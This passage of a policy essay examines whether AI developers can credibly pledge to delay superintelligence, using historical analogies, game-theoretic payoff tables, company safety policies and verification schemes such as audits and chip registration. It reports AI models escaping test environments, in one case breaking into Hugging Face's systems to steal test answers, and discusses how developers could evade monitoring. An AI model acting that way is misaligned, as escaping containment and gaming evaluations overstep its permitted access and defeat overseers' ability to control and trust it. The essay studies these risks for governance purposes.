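An accident nearly exposed the secret in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the large city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which some Western scientists found plausible, and the cause remained unsettled for more than a decade. The American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues could investigate on the spot only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In a 1994 paper in *Science*, they showed that most of the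 victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

### The defectors and the admission of 1992

People from inside the programme exposed it, which the treaty could not do. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France. He described a programme far larger than Western intelligence agencies had imagined. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's second-in-command, left for the United States in 1992 and confirmed the account in much more detail. He published a memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), under the name Ken Alibek.

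The British and American governments did not tell the public what Pasechnik had told them. They raised it privately with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, because they did not want to weaken him while the Cold War was ending. In January 1991 Soviet officials let a British and American team visit four sites, where staff evaded questions and kept the visitors away from equipment. For more than two years, several governments knew about the largest known breach of the treaty while their citizens did not. The governments may have had good diplomatic reasons for their silence, but it is another sign that a secrecy clause cannot rely on telling governments alone.

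Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, admitted to President George H. W. Bush in early 1992 that the programme had existed. He banned it by decree in April and acknowledged in May that the military had caused the deaths at Sverdlovsk. Russia declared to the United Nations that the offensive programme had run from 1946 to March 1992, but no senior Soviet official went to prison for breaking the treaty. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's non-military biological sites. The visits gradually stopped within a few years, and foreign inspectors never entered Russia's main military laboratories.

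Alibek's memoir suggests that the lack of inspections did harm even before anyone discovered the cheating. He and his colleagues assumed that the Americans were also breaking the treaty and that Nixon's renunciation was a trick. Alibek changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and found no weapons programme. The United States appears to have kept its promise for two decades without convincing the people it most needed to convince. Even an entirely honest AI developer would have the same difficulty if its rivals could not see inside its data centres.

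Biopreparat's cover worked because the same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. Data centres offer similar cover, though outsiders now have better ways to detect secret work. Members of the treaty negotiated over an inspection system for years, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial secrets at risk. AI developers are likely to raise the same objection about commercial secrets if they face inspections.

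### How superintelligence differs

The most serious difference is commercial value. Nobody was selling recombinant DNA products in 1974, and the medical market for embryo editing remains tiny. A 2019 analysis cited by Undark estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States are to couples who are almost certain to pass on one of 19 inherited diseases. Parents who want taller or cleverer children could be a much larger market, but scientists doubt editing would work well for such traits. A company that held back superintelligence would be giving up something investors value in trillions of dollars, so the restraint biologists showed in 1974 is weak evidence that developers would show similar restraint.

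Fewer groups could break a promise not to build superintelligence than a promise not to create gene-edited babies. He Jiankui needed a fertility clinic and a small team, whereas the most capable AI models require data centres that only a handful of companies and governments can afford. If training keeps getting cheaper, this advantage will shrink.

| Case | What happened | Number of builders | Commercial value | Visibility | Reversibility |
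|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heritable gene editing, from 2015 | One scientist broke the norm in secret; a journalist exposed him | Many; a small team is enough | Small for disease, possibly large for enhancement | Low until a birth, and often after it | Edits pass to descendants, but spread slowly |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1977 | Scientists kept the pause; citizens approved the work under stricter rules | Dozens of laboratories at first | Almost none in 1974, growing by 1977 | Fairly high among scientists who published | Laboratories could destroy samples, but not recall escaped bacteria |
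| Zwentendorf, 1978 | Voters refused a finished plant, and it never ran | One company, with government backing | Electricity for one country | Very high | Complete before start-up, at a cost of about €1 billion |
| Biological weapons, from 1972 | The Soviet Union broke the treaty for about 17 years after it came into force | Any state with a developed biological industry | None for the weapons | Very low, because peaceful work uses the same equipment | States can destroy stocks, but not the knowledge |
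| Superintelligence | Not yet built | A handful of companies and states | Possibly trillions of dollars | Data centres are visible, but their work is not | Good before training, doubtful afterwards |

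## Keeping the promise while rivals compete

If a company holds off on building superintelligence, a rival may build it instead. The public then faces the same danger, and the company that waited has lost its business. A simple game with two developers shows why a promise by only one of them is fragile and what would make it more likely to hold.

### Two developers, one choice

Suppose only developers A and B are close to superintelligence. Each decides whether to wait for the public's consent or to race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are illustrative and represent how good each outcome is for each developer.

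| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by waiting and 1 by racing. A does one point better by racing in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

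Even if A's promise is sincere, B still does better by racing. Racing gets B 4 instead of 3 if it believes the promise, and keeps it from ending up with 0 if it doesn't.

A penalty for racing can change the outcome. Let F be its size and q the probability that a racer incurs it, so racing lowers a developer's expected payoff by qF. If the rival waits, the developer gets 4 − qF by racing and 3 by waiting. If the rival races, the developer gets 1 − qF by racing and 0 by waiting. In both cases, waiting is better if qF is greater than 1. If racers have an even chance of escaping punishment, F has to be more than 2. If they escape nine times out of ten, F has to be more than 10, which is two and a half times the value of winning the race.

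The penalty has to apply to both developers. If only A signs a contract that punishes it for racing, A waits, B races, and A gets a payoff of 0. A one-sided promise that is hard to break can therefore leave the developer that makes it worse off than a vague one would, which may partly explain why companies prefer vague promises.

### When the winner suffers too

The table assumes that winning the race alone is the best result, but a superintelligence that nobody can control would endanger everyone, including its maker. Suppose this risk lowers the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same. A now does better by waiting if B waits (3 against 2), but still does better by racing if B races (1 against 0).

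A's decision then depends on p, the probability that B will wait:

- Waiting gives A an average of 3p.
- Racing gives A an average of 2p + 1 × (1 − p), or 1 + p.

Waiting is better for A when 3p is greater than 1 + p, so A should wait if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to wait. The same is true for B. Landemore and Tang compare the race to this kind of game, which is called a stag hunt. The developers can end up in a stable situation where both wait or both race, depending on how much they trust each other.

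In this version of the game, even a weak penalty helps. It lowers the average payoff of racing to 1 + p − qF, so waiting is the better choice once p is greater than (1 − qF)/2. If qF is 0.4, which is too small to deter anyone in the first game, a developer only needs to be more than 30% confident that its rival will wait.

More rivals make trust harder, because only one has to race for the restraint to fail. If a developer has six rivals and each is 90% likely to wait, independently of the others, the chance that all six wait is 53%. If each is 85% likely, the chance falls to 38%.

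Whether real developers are in the first or second game depends on how dangerous they think superintelligence is. Suppose winning alone is worth 4 if all goes well and −16 if it ends in catastrophe. At Dean Ball's estimate of a 0.01% risk of catastrophe, the average is 3.998, and the temptation to race alone is almost as strong as it would be with no risk. At 5% the average is 3, and the temptation disappears. At 10% it is 2, as in the second game.

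Some people in the industry hold views that would put them in the second game. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade. In the same article, Altman said a 10% risk of catastrophe was unacceptable. But a chief executive may believe that the risk is 10% if a rival builds superintelligence and 2% if his own company does. Someone who believes this will race even in the second game and feel justified in doing so.

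Unlike A and B, developers also make this choice repeatedly. A developer can slow down a little, see whether the others follow, and speed up again if they don't. This makes cooperation easier until somebody is about to build superintelligence, because a developer that had built it might never need to worry about its rivals' reaction.

### Pledges that bind only when others join

A conditional pledge binds its maker only once a stated number of others have made the same pledge, so nobody risks waiting alone and ending up with a payoff of 0.

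*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a 2026 proposal, would apply this idea to individual employees. Each would sign a statement promising to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least K months if at least N employees from each of the leading developers signed. The proposal leaves N and K open. Signers could take a holiday or unpaid leave, or come to work and do only safety research. The developers listed include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek.

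Signers would give their real names and prove where they worked, but the organisers would keep the names secret unless enough people joined. Until then, a website would show only a count for each company, under labels such as "Org. A", so employees could see how close the pledge was to taking effect without exposing themselves to their managers. The author would start with a survey to find out which values of N and K researchers could accept, and hoped somebody else would run the project.

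The main difficulty is that people could lose their jobs once the pledge takes effect. Those on an H-1B, a common American work visa, would then have 60 days to find another sponsor, and researchers in China might face worse. Organisers would also have to confirm that someone worked for a developer without alerting the developer, and the author knows of no risk-free way to do this. A reader replied that progress may come to depend more on computing resources than on researchers. If AI takes over most of the research, a walkout will achieve very little, so this kind of pledge may be useful only for a short time.

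A company could make a conditional pledge with fewer of these problems, since it has no manager to hide from. It might promise to observe the consent clause once every other leading developer makes the same promise, so signing would not restrict it before then. This could be enough in the second game, where each developer mainly needs a reason to expect the others to wait. In the first game, a developer that breaks the pledge after everyone has joined still gets 4 instead of 3, so penalties are also needed to deter cheating.

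Choosing how many developers must sign before the pledge takes effect is also difficult. If every developer has to join, the most reckless one can block the pledge, but if five out of seven are enough, those five have to wait while the other two carry on. A sensible compromise might be to count computing power instead of companies, so that the pledge takes effect once its signers control, say, 90% of the chips suitable for training the largest models.

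A developer could promise openness unconditionally and make only its promise to wait for majority public consent depend on what rivals do. Telling the public what its models can do gives away some commercial information, but the developer can keep working on them.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made a different sort of conditional promise in its 2018 Charter. The company worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race with no time for safety, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

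This clause gives a developer that falls behind less reason to cut corners, because it expects to join the winner. But OpenAI would decide whether the other project was close, safety-conscious and value-aligned, and any company can find fault with a competitor's values. The clause would also give one developer the combined resources of two, which is the concentration of power that many critics of superintelligence fear.

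The clause may no longer formally stand, since Altman published new company principles in April 2026, and in practice OpenAI is not following it. By September 2026, a rival that describes itself as safety-conscious had arguably pulled ahead, and its chief executive had written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. OpenAI could dispute that this met the trigger, but it kept competing and began to discuss a joint slowdown. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described pacing as a combination of collective action by the leading developers and government measures that change their incentives. OpenAI has neither explicitly withdrawn the clause nor applied it, so the clause does little to help rivals predict what OpenAI will do.

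### How earlier company promises fared

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including outside testing of their models, protection of model weights and public reports on what the models could do. Nine more companies joined over the following year. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all 16 in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), based on what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for model weight security was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

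A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would also have scored zero, so the study measures disclosure more than conduct. But outsiders can judge companies only by what they disclose. A rival deciding whether to trust these companies would have had no evidence from most of them on one of the most important commitments.

Promises with numbers in them have not always done better. Also in July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported the following May that the team responsible never received close to that amount, and by then OpenAI had dissolved it. xAI set itself a May 2025 deadline for finishing its safety policy and missed it by about three months. Neither company seems to have faced any penalty, so in the game's terms qF was close to zero.

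### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the clearest promise by any developer to stop on its own. The policy sorted models by level of danger and set safety measures for each level. If its models advanced faster than its safety measures, Anthropic would pause training or delay release until the measures caught up. It could relax these rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments.

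The second version, in October 2024, added a broader exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act. The exception no longer required a rogue state, so an ordinary competitor could trigger it.

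In February 2026, less than two and a half years after Anthropic promised to stop whenever safety fell behind, the third version dropped the promise to pause regardless of what others did. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. According to TIME, the company would now consider a delay only if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

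Anthropic changed the policy openly and gave its reasons, which are those of developer A in the first table. It may well be true that a lone pause in 2026 would have let less careful companies take the lead, but this was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise knowing that it had competitors. The difference in 2026 was that Anthropic was more likely to have to give something up to keep the promise.

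Amodei's November essay offers a partial answer to the problem of acting alone. It describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice and its rivals copy it to avoid losing staff and customers. When people join Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. In the game, the gain in reputation would raise the payoff for waiting alone above 0, and a developer would wait if that gain were worth more than 1.

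In September 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators whether or not anyone else did. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News. But hosting evaluators takes little more than office space and equipment, and rivals have much less reason to copy a company that gives up its best model for a year. Amodei also admits that setting an example works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

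### The employees ask for help

In July 2026 employees of the leading developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". *Pacing the Frontier* asks only that the US government help prepare for a slowdown, not that anyone slow down yet.

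*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the statement came after two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, and that the developers want neutral, government-backed rules that bind them all at the same time.

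OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, gives an early count of signers by employer:

| Employer | Signers | Employees listed on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Many Meta employees also signed, but xAI was conspicuously absent. These shares are well below what a strike would need, although the signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. An employee also gives up nothing by asking the government to prepare for a slowdown, while one who signed the conditional pledge might lose a career.

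Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the wording was too soft. He said that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapse, somebody would close it immediately. That is a fair criticism of the statement as a warning, but the mild wording probably allowed so many senior people to sign. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI came closest to the two clauses by calling for decisions about the pace of AI to go through democratic processes, which he said required companies to be more open about their training and internal deployment.

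### The agreement of September 2026

In early September the chief executives began to say much the same in public. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had already warned that developers might need to slow down as research became automated and monitoring became less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Within days Altman, Amodei and Musk had all said that AI development needed to slow down.

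They shared an opinion but signed no agreement. Oreskovic reports that Fortune's editor asked Altman why he did not meet with Amodei, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to make a plan. Altman answered, "I think that will happen." But he had also told his staff it was unclear whether all the other companies would agree. Nobody had explained whether a pact would mean a complete stop or a slower pace, or how the companies would monitor one another.

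Amodei's plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* shows how far a company is willing to act alone. Of its three steps, Anthropic took only the first, embedded evaluators, without waiting for others. The second step, which includes limits on the speed of progress, requires the whole industry, and the third requires other governments. Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, reads this as an admission that safety concerns conflict with commercial and geopolitical competition. She is right, although acting alone only on the first step would also be the rational strategy in the game.

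Some people doubted the executives' motives. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. A slowdown is most attractive to whoever is ahead when it starts. This gives the companies trailing his a reason to refuse, and it is a good argument for letting someone outside the industry set the pace, though it doesn't make Amodei insincere.

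No joint limit on the pace of development seems to have followed. The White House Accord at the end of the month left the companies to police themselves, as Basu put it. The executives had come unusually close to a shared promise for rivals, but stopped short of commitments that would have required them to give something up.

### OpenAI slows down alone

OpenAI did act on its own twice. In its safety rules, it pledges to pause development if a model reaches a "critical" level of risk, until the company has better controls. After the attack on Hugging Face, some outside experts thought a model might have reached this level, but OpenAI did not confirm it. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August the company said it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in Astra, its next model, and slowed the model's development.

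On 18 August, OpenAI gave its reasons for slowing training in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, citing both the attack and the early evidence about Astra. 刘 (2026) reports in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, for the Chinese business news service Yicai, that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. It had since resumed some of this work but was still holding back its largest planned run. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that the company moved resources to safety.

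OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after an agent in a sealed test environment found a gap in its network filters on the 20th and reached a public chatbot. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that an automatic monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and that OpenAI abandoned the training run and planned to start a new one. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the security upgrades after the first attack were insufficient. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). On 28 September it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent but "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

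OpenAI later said the September pause hurt it competitively. The harm is hard to measure, but some of it is visible. 刘 reports that monitoring alone uses computing power equal to about 20% of the activity it covers, and that Altman expected the August pause to delay later releases. The company also put off its stock market listing for the year while it worked on safety. It already trailed Anthropic in revenue, with $6.7 billion in the second quarter against more than $11.5 billion, and some of its investors were already unhappy.

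OpenAI's rivals responded in different ways. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's August pause with the stance of Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that the real danger was a few companies controlling AI. According to 北京商报, Anthropic suspended non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability after its own models had escaped from tests.

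These pauses are the best evidence that a developer can hold back while others carry on. But OpenAI was responding to failures in its own systems, which it would have had to fix anyway, and it decided for itself when to start again. ChatGPT stayed on sale throughout, and by late November the company had released GPT-6.2. A company that can pause for some weeks may be unable to wait the year or more that a referendum would take. The reader who replied to the researchers' pledge estimated that the less trustworthy developers were only two to five months behind the leaders. If that is right, a leader that waited for a referendum would lose its lead well before the vote.

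Outsiders also could not tell what a pause meant. Some commenters quoted by 刘 suspected it was marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. A rival that suspects the same will not raise its estimate of p, even if the pause is a real sacrifice.

### Competition law

Companies that want to wait together also face antitrust law, which can make it illegal for competitors to agree to hold back a product. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can be fined $100 million or more, its executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

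Good intentions are a weak defence under competition law. In 1978 a professional society of engineers argued before the US Supreme Court that it had banned its members from competing on price because cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court refused to accept an argument that competition itself was harmful, and left that question to Congress. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. The agreement to hold back technology was an offence even though the companies had not fixed prices.

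A pact to postpone superintelligence would have a far better purpose than the carmakers' agreement, and a court might well recognize that, but no company can be sure in advance. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Altman told reporters that OpenAI did not have to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety. The two views are compatible because companies can usually share safety standards and incident reports lawfully, while a joint limit on how fast they improve their products is much riskier.

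Competition law poses a greater risk to a conditional pledge than to a promise a developer makes on its own. A developer that independently promises to wait for a vote has made no agreement with anyone. A conditional pledge looks more like a deal, since each signer in effect offers its rivals restraint in exchange for theirs. Companies could reduce the legal risk by getting approval first. The Department of Justice will tell companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they submit. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a legal defence, as it did for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. Both routes depend on an administration that wants a slowdown, which Trump has rejected.

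Companies can legally campaign together for a law that would bind them all. An executive who blames competition law for a failure to slow down should therefore be able to show that the company has asked for an exemption.

### China as the reason not to wait

China is the rival that American developers and officials name most often. Nolan describes a long-held belief that a pause would give China an advantage, and Amodei shares this worry. The concern is serious because an American company's promise doesn't bind Chinese laboratories, and the Chinese government would be hard to inspect.

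But the argument supports less than the people who make it often suggest. If Chinese developers are a year behind, an American company could wait for most of that year without losing to them. And the competition that hurt OpenAI in 2026 came mainly from other American companies. Competition from China does not explain why OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not wait for one another, at least while their joint lead lasted.

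China's leaders would also suffer from a superintelligence that nobody could control. If they believe the risk is substantial, the United States and China are in the second game, and each needs only enough confidence in the other. According to thezvi, Ball thinks coordination between the two countries would be enough to begin with.

According to ABC News, Amodei ranks possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compares a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles and left each side with its deterrent. He thinks slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. The consent clause is much more demanding,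 because it requires a complete stop at the line until the public has voted. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which falls far short of any of these agreements.

### Exit clauses

A developer worried about rivals will want an exit clause in its promise, which is reasonable in principle. If its rival races, a developer that promised to wait only while the rival waits gets a payoff of 1, instead of the 0 it would get by continuing to wait. A conditional pledge gives the same protection, but it binds nobody until others join, whereas an exit clause binds the developer until others leave. The problem with an exit clause is who decides that the others have left.

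| Exit | Example | How it weakens the promise | A narrower version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival is about to build it | Anthropic's policy of 2024 | A rumour about a rival can release the developer | An outside panel confirms it from evidence |
| A hostile state is about to build it | Anthropic's policy of 2023 | Secret intelligence may be the only evidence | The legislature votes to release the developer |
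| The developer is no longer ahead | Anthropic's policy of 2026 | The promise ends when competition begins to hurt | No such exit |
| The developer judges the system safe | Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if safety proved impossible | The company takes back the decision it gave the public | No such exit |
| The developer may revise the promise | Most company safety policies | Any promise lasts only until it becomes expensive | A year's notice, during which the old terms apply |

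An exit that releases a developer from its promise when a rival makes progress is most dangerous when several developers have it. Suppose A may race if B is about to build superintelligence, and B may race if A is. A false report that B is about to build would release A, and A's preparations would then release B. Both would be racing because of a mistake, while still keeping to the letter of their promises. The false report would not have released either developer if their promises had no such exit.

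OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 contains a somewhat more careful version. The company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But it must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. A rumour about secret work would not be enough, because the condition is a release, which is public. This condition suits a promise about superintelligence poorly, because by the time a rival releases one, it is too late to respond.

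A workable exit might therefore require that a rival has crossed the stop line in training, with an outside panel judging the evidence. The developer would announce that it intended to leave, then wait 30 days so that the rival could show that it had not crossed the line and governments could intervene. The exit would release the developer only from the consent clause, so it would still have to tell the public that it was racing and how far it had got.

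## How outsiders could check that the promise is kept

An outside panel can judge whether a rival has crossed its stop line only if somebody brings it evidence. The public needs similar evidence about the developer that made the promise. To verify that a developer is keeping its promise, outsiders need to establish both whether a declared project is what the developer says it is and whether an undeclared project exists.

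A developer can help outsiders check its declared projects by letting auditors in and showing them its records. It is harder for the developer to prove that it has no other projects, and it can prove nothing about its rivals. People looking for a hidden project have to search for what it needs, such as chips, buildings, electricity and staff. Much of that work requires governments, because a charity cannot force a chip maker to hand over its sales records or a landlord to open a warehouse.

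### Auditing a declared project

Outside audits have progressed far enough that METR's 2026 Frontier Risk Report could examine the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A METR employee who worked on the report describes the process in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence.

METR sent the companies a questionnaire. Every question had to relate clearly to the risk that AI would pursue goals its makers did not intend, so METR could not make open requests such as "describe your training process in detail". One person compared the process to checking a building's security without its blueprints, by asking, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they chose. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss the material. When more people read it,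 they raised many points that the group had not considered.

An audit like this depends heavily on the company's honesty. For example, all four companies said they did not use designs that let a model reason in "neuralese", a private code of numbers that people cannot read. These answers are useful because any lie would be on the record, but a company with a secret second model could leave it out of its answers.

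Evaluators embedded in a company can see more. METR's first exercise of this kind lasted three weeks and involved one employee. He could not tell even his own manager how it was going, so nobody outside could question his judgement while he was there. One person also can't watch a company with thousands of staff. Anthropic's plan to give evaluators employee-like access goes further, and the METR employee is especially hopeful about this approach.

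An auditor checking the proposed promise should probably start with the chips, because a developer can more easily leave a model off a list than train one without hardware. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume in the MIRI draft agreement, a developer with 100,000 H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one H100 chip) could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 training operations in a 30-day month. If the auditor matched 99% of that to declared work, the remaining 1% would still be enough for a run of 2.6 × 10^24 operations, well above the draft's threshold for banned training. A promise with a higher threshold is easier to check, because a forbidden run of 10^26 operations would use almost 40% of the month's computing capacity and be very hard to overlook.

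To check the developer's regular reports on internal deployment, an auditor could draw a random sample of the tasks that AI agents had performed and read the logs. If the developer had misdescribed 1% of the tasks, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one misdescribed task. This works only if every task is logged, so the auditor would also have to compare the logs with the chips' activity.

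### Total research transparency

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a much more radical proposal. In its detailed scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors call it Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In an interview summarised in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo lists total research transparency among the plan's four principles. He told Axios, in *First look*, that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could "check the AI company's homework".

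The project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* explains who would see which information. Companies would train models and run experiments only in research data centres, where American and Chinese monitors would make sure the companies logged their work. Separate data centres would run approved models for customers. The research centres' records would go into three databases.

| Database | What it contains | Who can read it |
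|---|---|---|
| Opaque internal | Model weights, the models' internal activity, some training data and settings | No human, inside or outside the company |
| Transparent internal | Code, prompts, the models' written reasoning and all other records | People inside the secure site; others can request material |
| Public | Everything that enters or leaves the site | Everyone |

Anyone could buy computing time in a research centre and run experiments on the latest models, or have an AI search the internal records and write a report. To make the models' weights harder to steal, the centre would send out only about one megabyte a second. Even with the whole connection, a thief would need nearly 12 days to copy out a trillion-byte model. Theft would still be possible, but the thief would also have to hide the model in traffic that everybody could read.

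This system would make cheating hard because a developer could not predict who would examine its records or what they would look for. Rival companies would be the best-qualified examiners and would have a strong motive to report a breach. The METR employee points out that rules could also be simpler. They would not have to cover every possible evasion in advance, as they do with a small team of auditors, because thousands of experts could recognise a breach of a rule's spirit and say so immediately.

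Plan A would start with a cruder deal, which Planned Obsolescence describes as a stopgap that governments could put together quickly and then develop into a mature system. In the scenario, large-scale AI research stops completely for about six months in 2029. Inspectors could enforce such a stop with declarations of computing power and physical visits, without seeing anyone's code. The consent clause would be somewhat harder to check, because a developer waiting for a vote could still train models below the stop line.

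### The case against opening everything

Under total transparency, anyone running a secret project could copy the methods that declared projects publish. The AI Futures Project considered two more secretive alternatives. Under "filtered transparency", researchers and auditors would work inside a secure site and publish reports with sensitive parts removed. Under "algorithmic security", they could not leave the site or send information out. The group guesses that about 67% of advances in algorithms would leak under total transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. It calls these figures very rough and says its members are not security experts.

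If the figures are roughly right, filtering would prevent less leakage than one might expect, because researchers remember what they have learned. The project prefers full openness because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects. It would also limit leaks by discouraging new algorithms. The argument for openness works better for a treaty than for one company's promise, because a company that published its methods while its rivals published nothing would give them its main commercial advantage and might make a race more likely.

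The trade secrets are also extremely valuable. The METR employee admits that governments would have to force the world's most powerful companies to give them up, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The AI Futures Project expects the leading companies and much of the American government to object. It also concedes that companies might avoid research that could embarrass them, such as tests for bad behaviour, if they could not keep the results private.

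Filtered transparency therefore seems the better choice for a single developer, as long as an outside body, not the company, decides what to remove from the reports. That condition would fix the worst weakness of the 2026 audits.

### Registering and inspecting the world's chips

None of this would expose a laboratory that had never declared itself. Scher and colleagues set out the most complete procedure for finding one. In the 2026 conference version of their draft, they present it as what the prohibition demanded by the Statement on Superintelligence could look like in practice. It has six parts:

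1. **Register.** Within 120 days, each country lists every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, with its location and the chips' serial numbers, and moves the chips to declared sites. It updates the list at least every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips stay on the list until officials certify their destruction.
2. **Production.** Monitors follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site.
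3. **Use.** Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras watch the sites. Instruments measure power, heat and network traffic, and inspectors can repeat some of the declared computations to see whether the results match. If they can't tell what the chips are doing, the owner has to switch them off.
4. **Training.** A developer planning a medium-sized run submits its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
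5. **Research.** Officials interview AI researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in organisations that could easily hide forbidden research.
6. **Suspicion.** The United States and China investigate with their own intelligence services and can ask for an inspection of a suspected site.

Monitoring production is the most practical part because few companies can make advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could also check how chips are used, because training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. They could prevent most large training runs by allowing only slow cables.

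A register that covered only new chips would soon include most of the world's computing power. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, chips made in the past year account for about 70% of the total. But the remaining 30% would be enough for many secret projects, so Scher and colleagues insist on finding the old chips too. They think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and many of those chips may not appear in any record a foreign inspector could obtain.

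### Watching data centres from above

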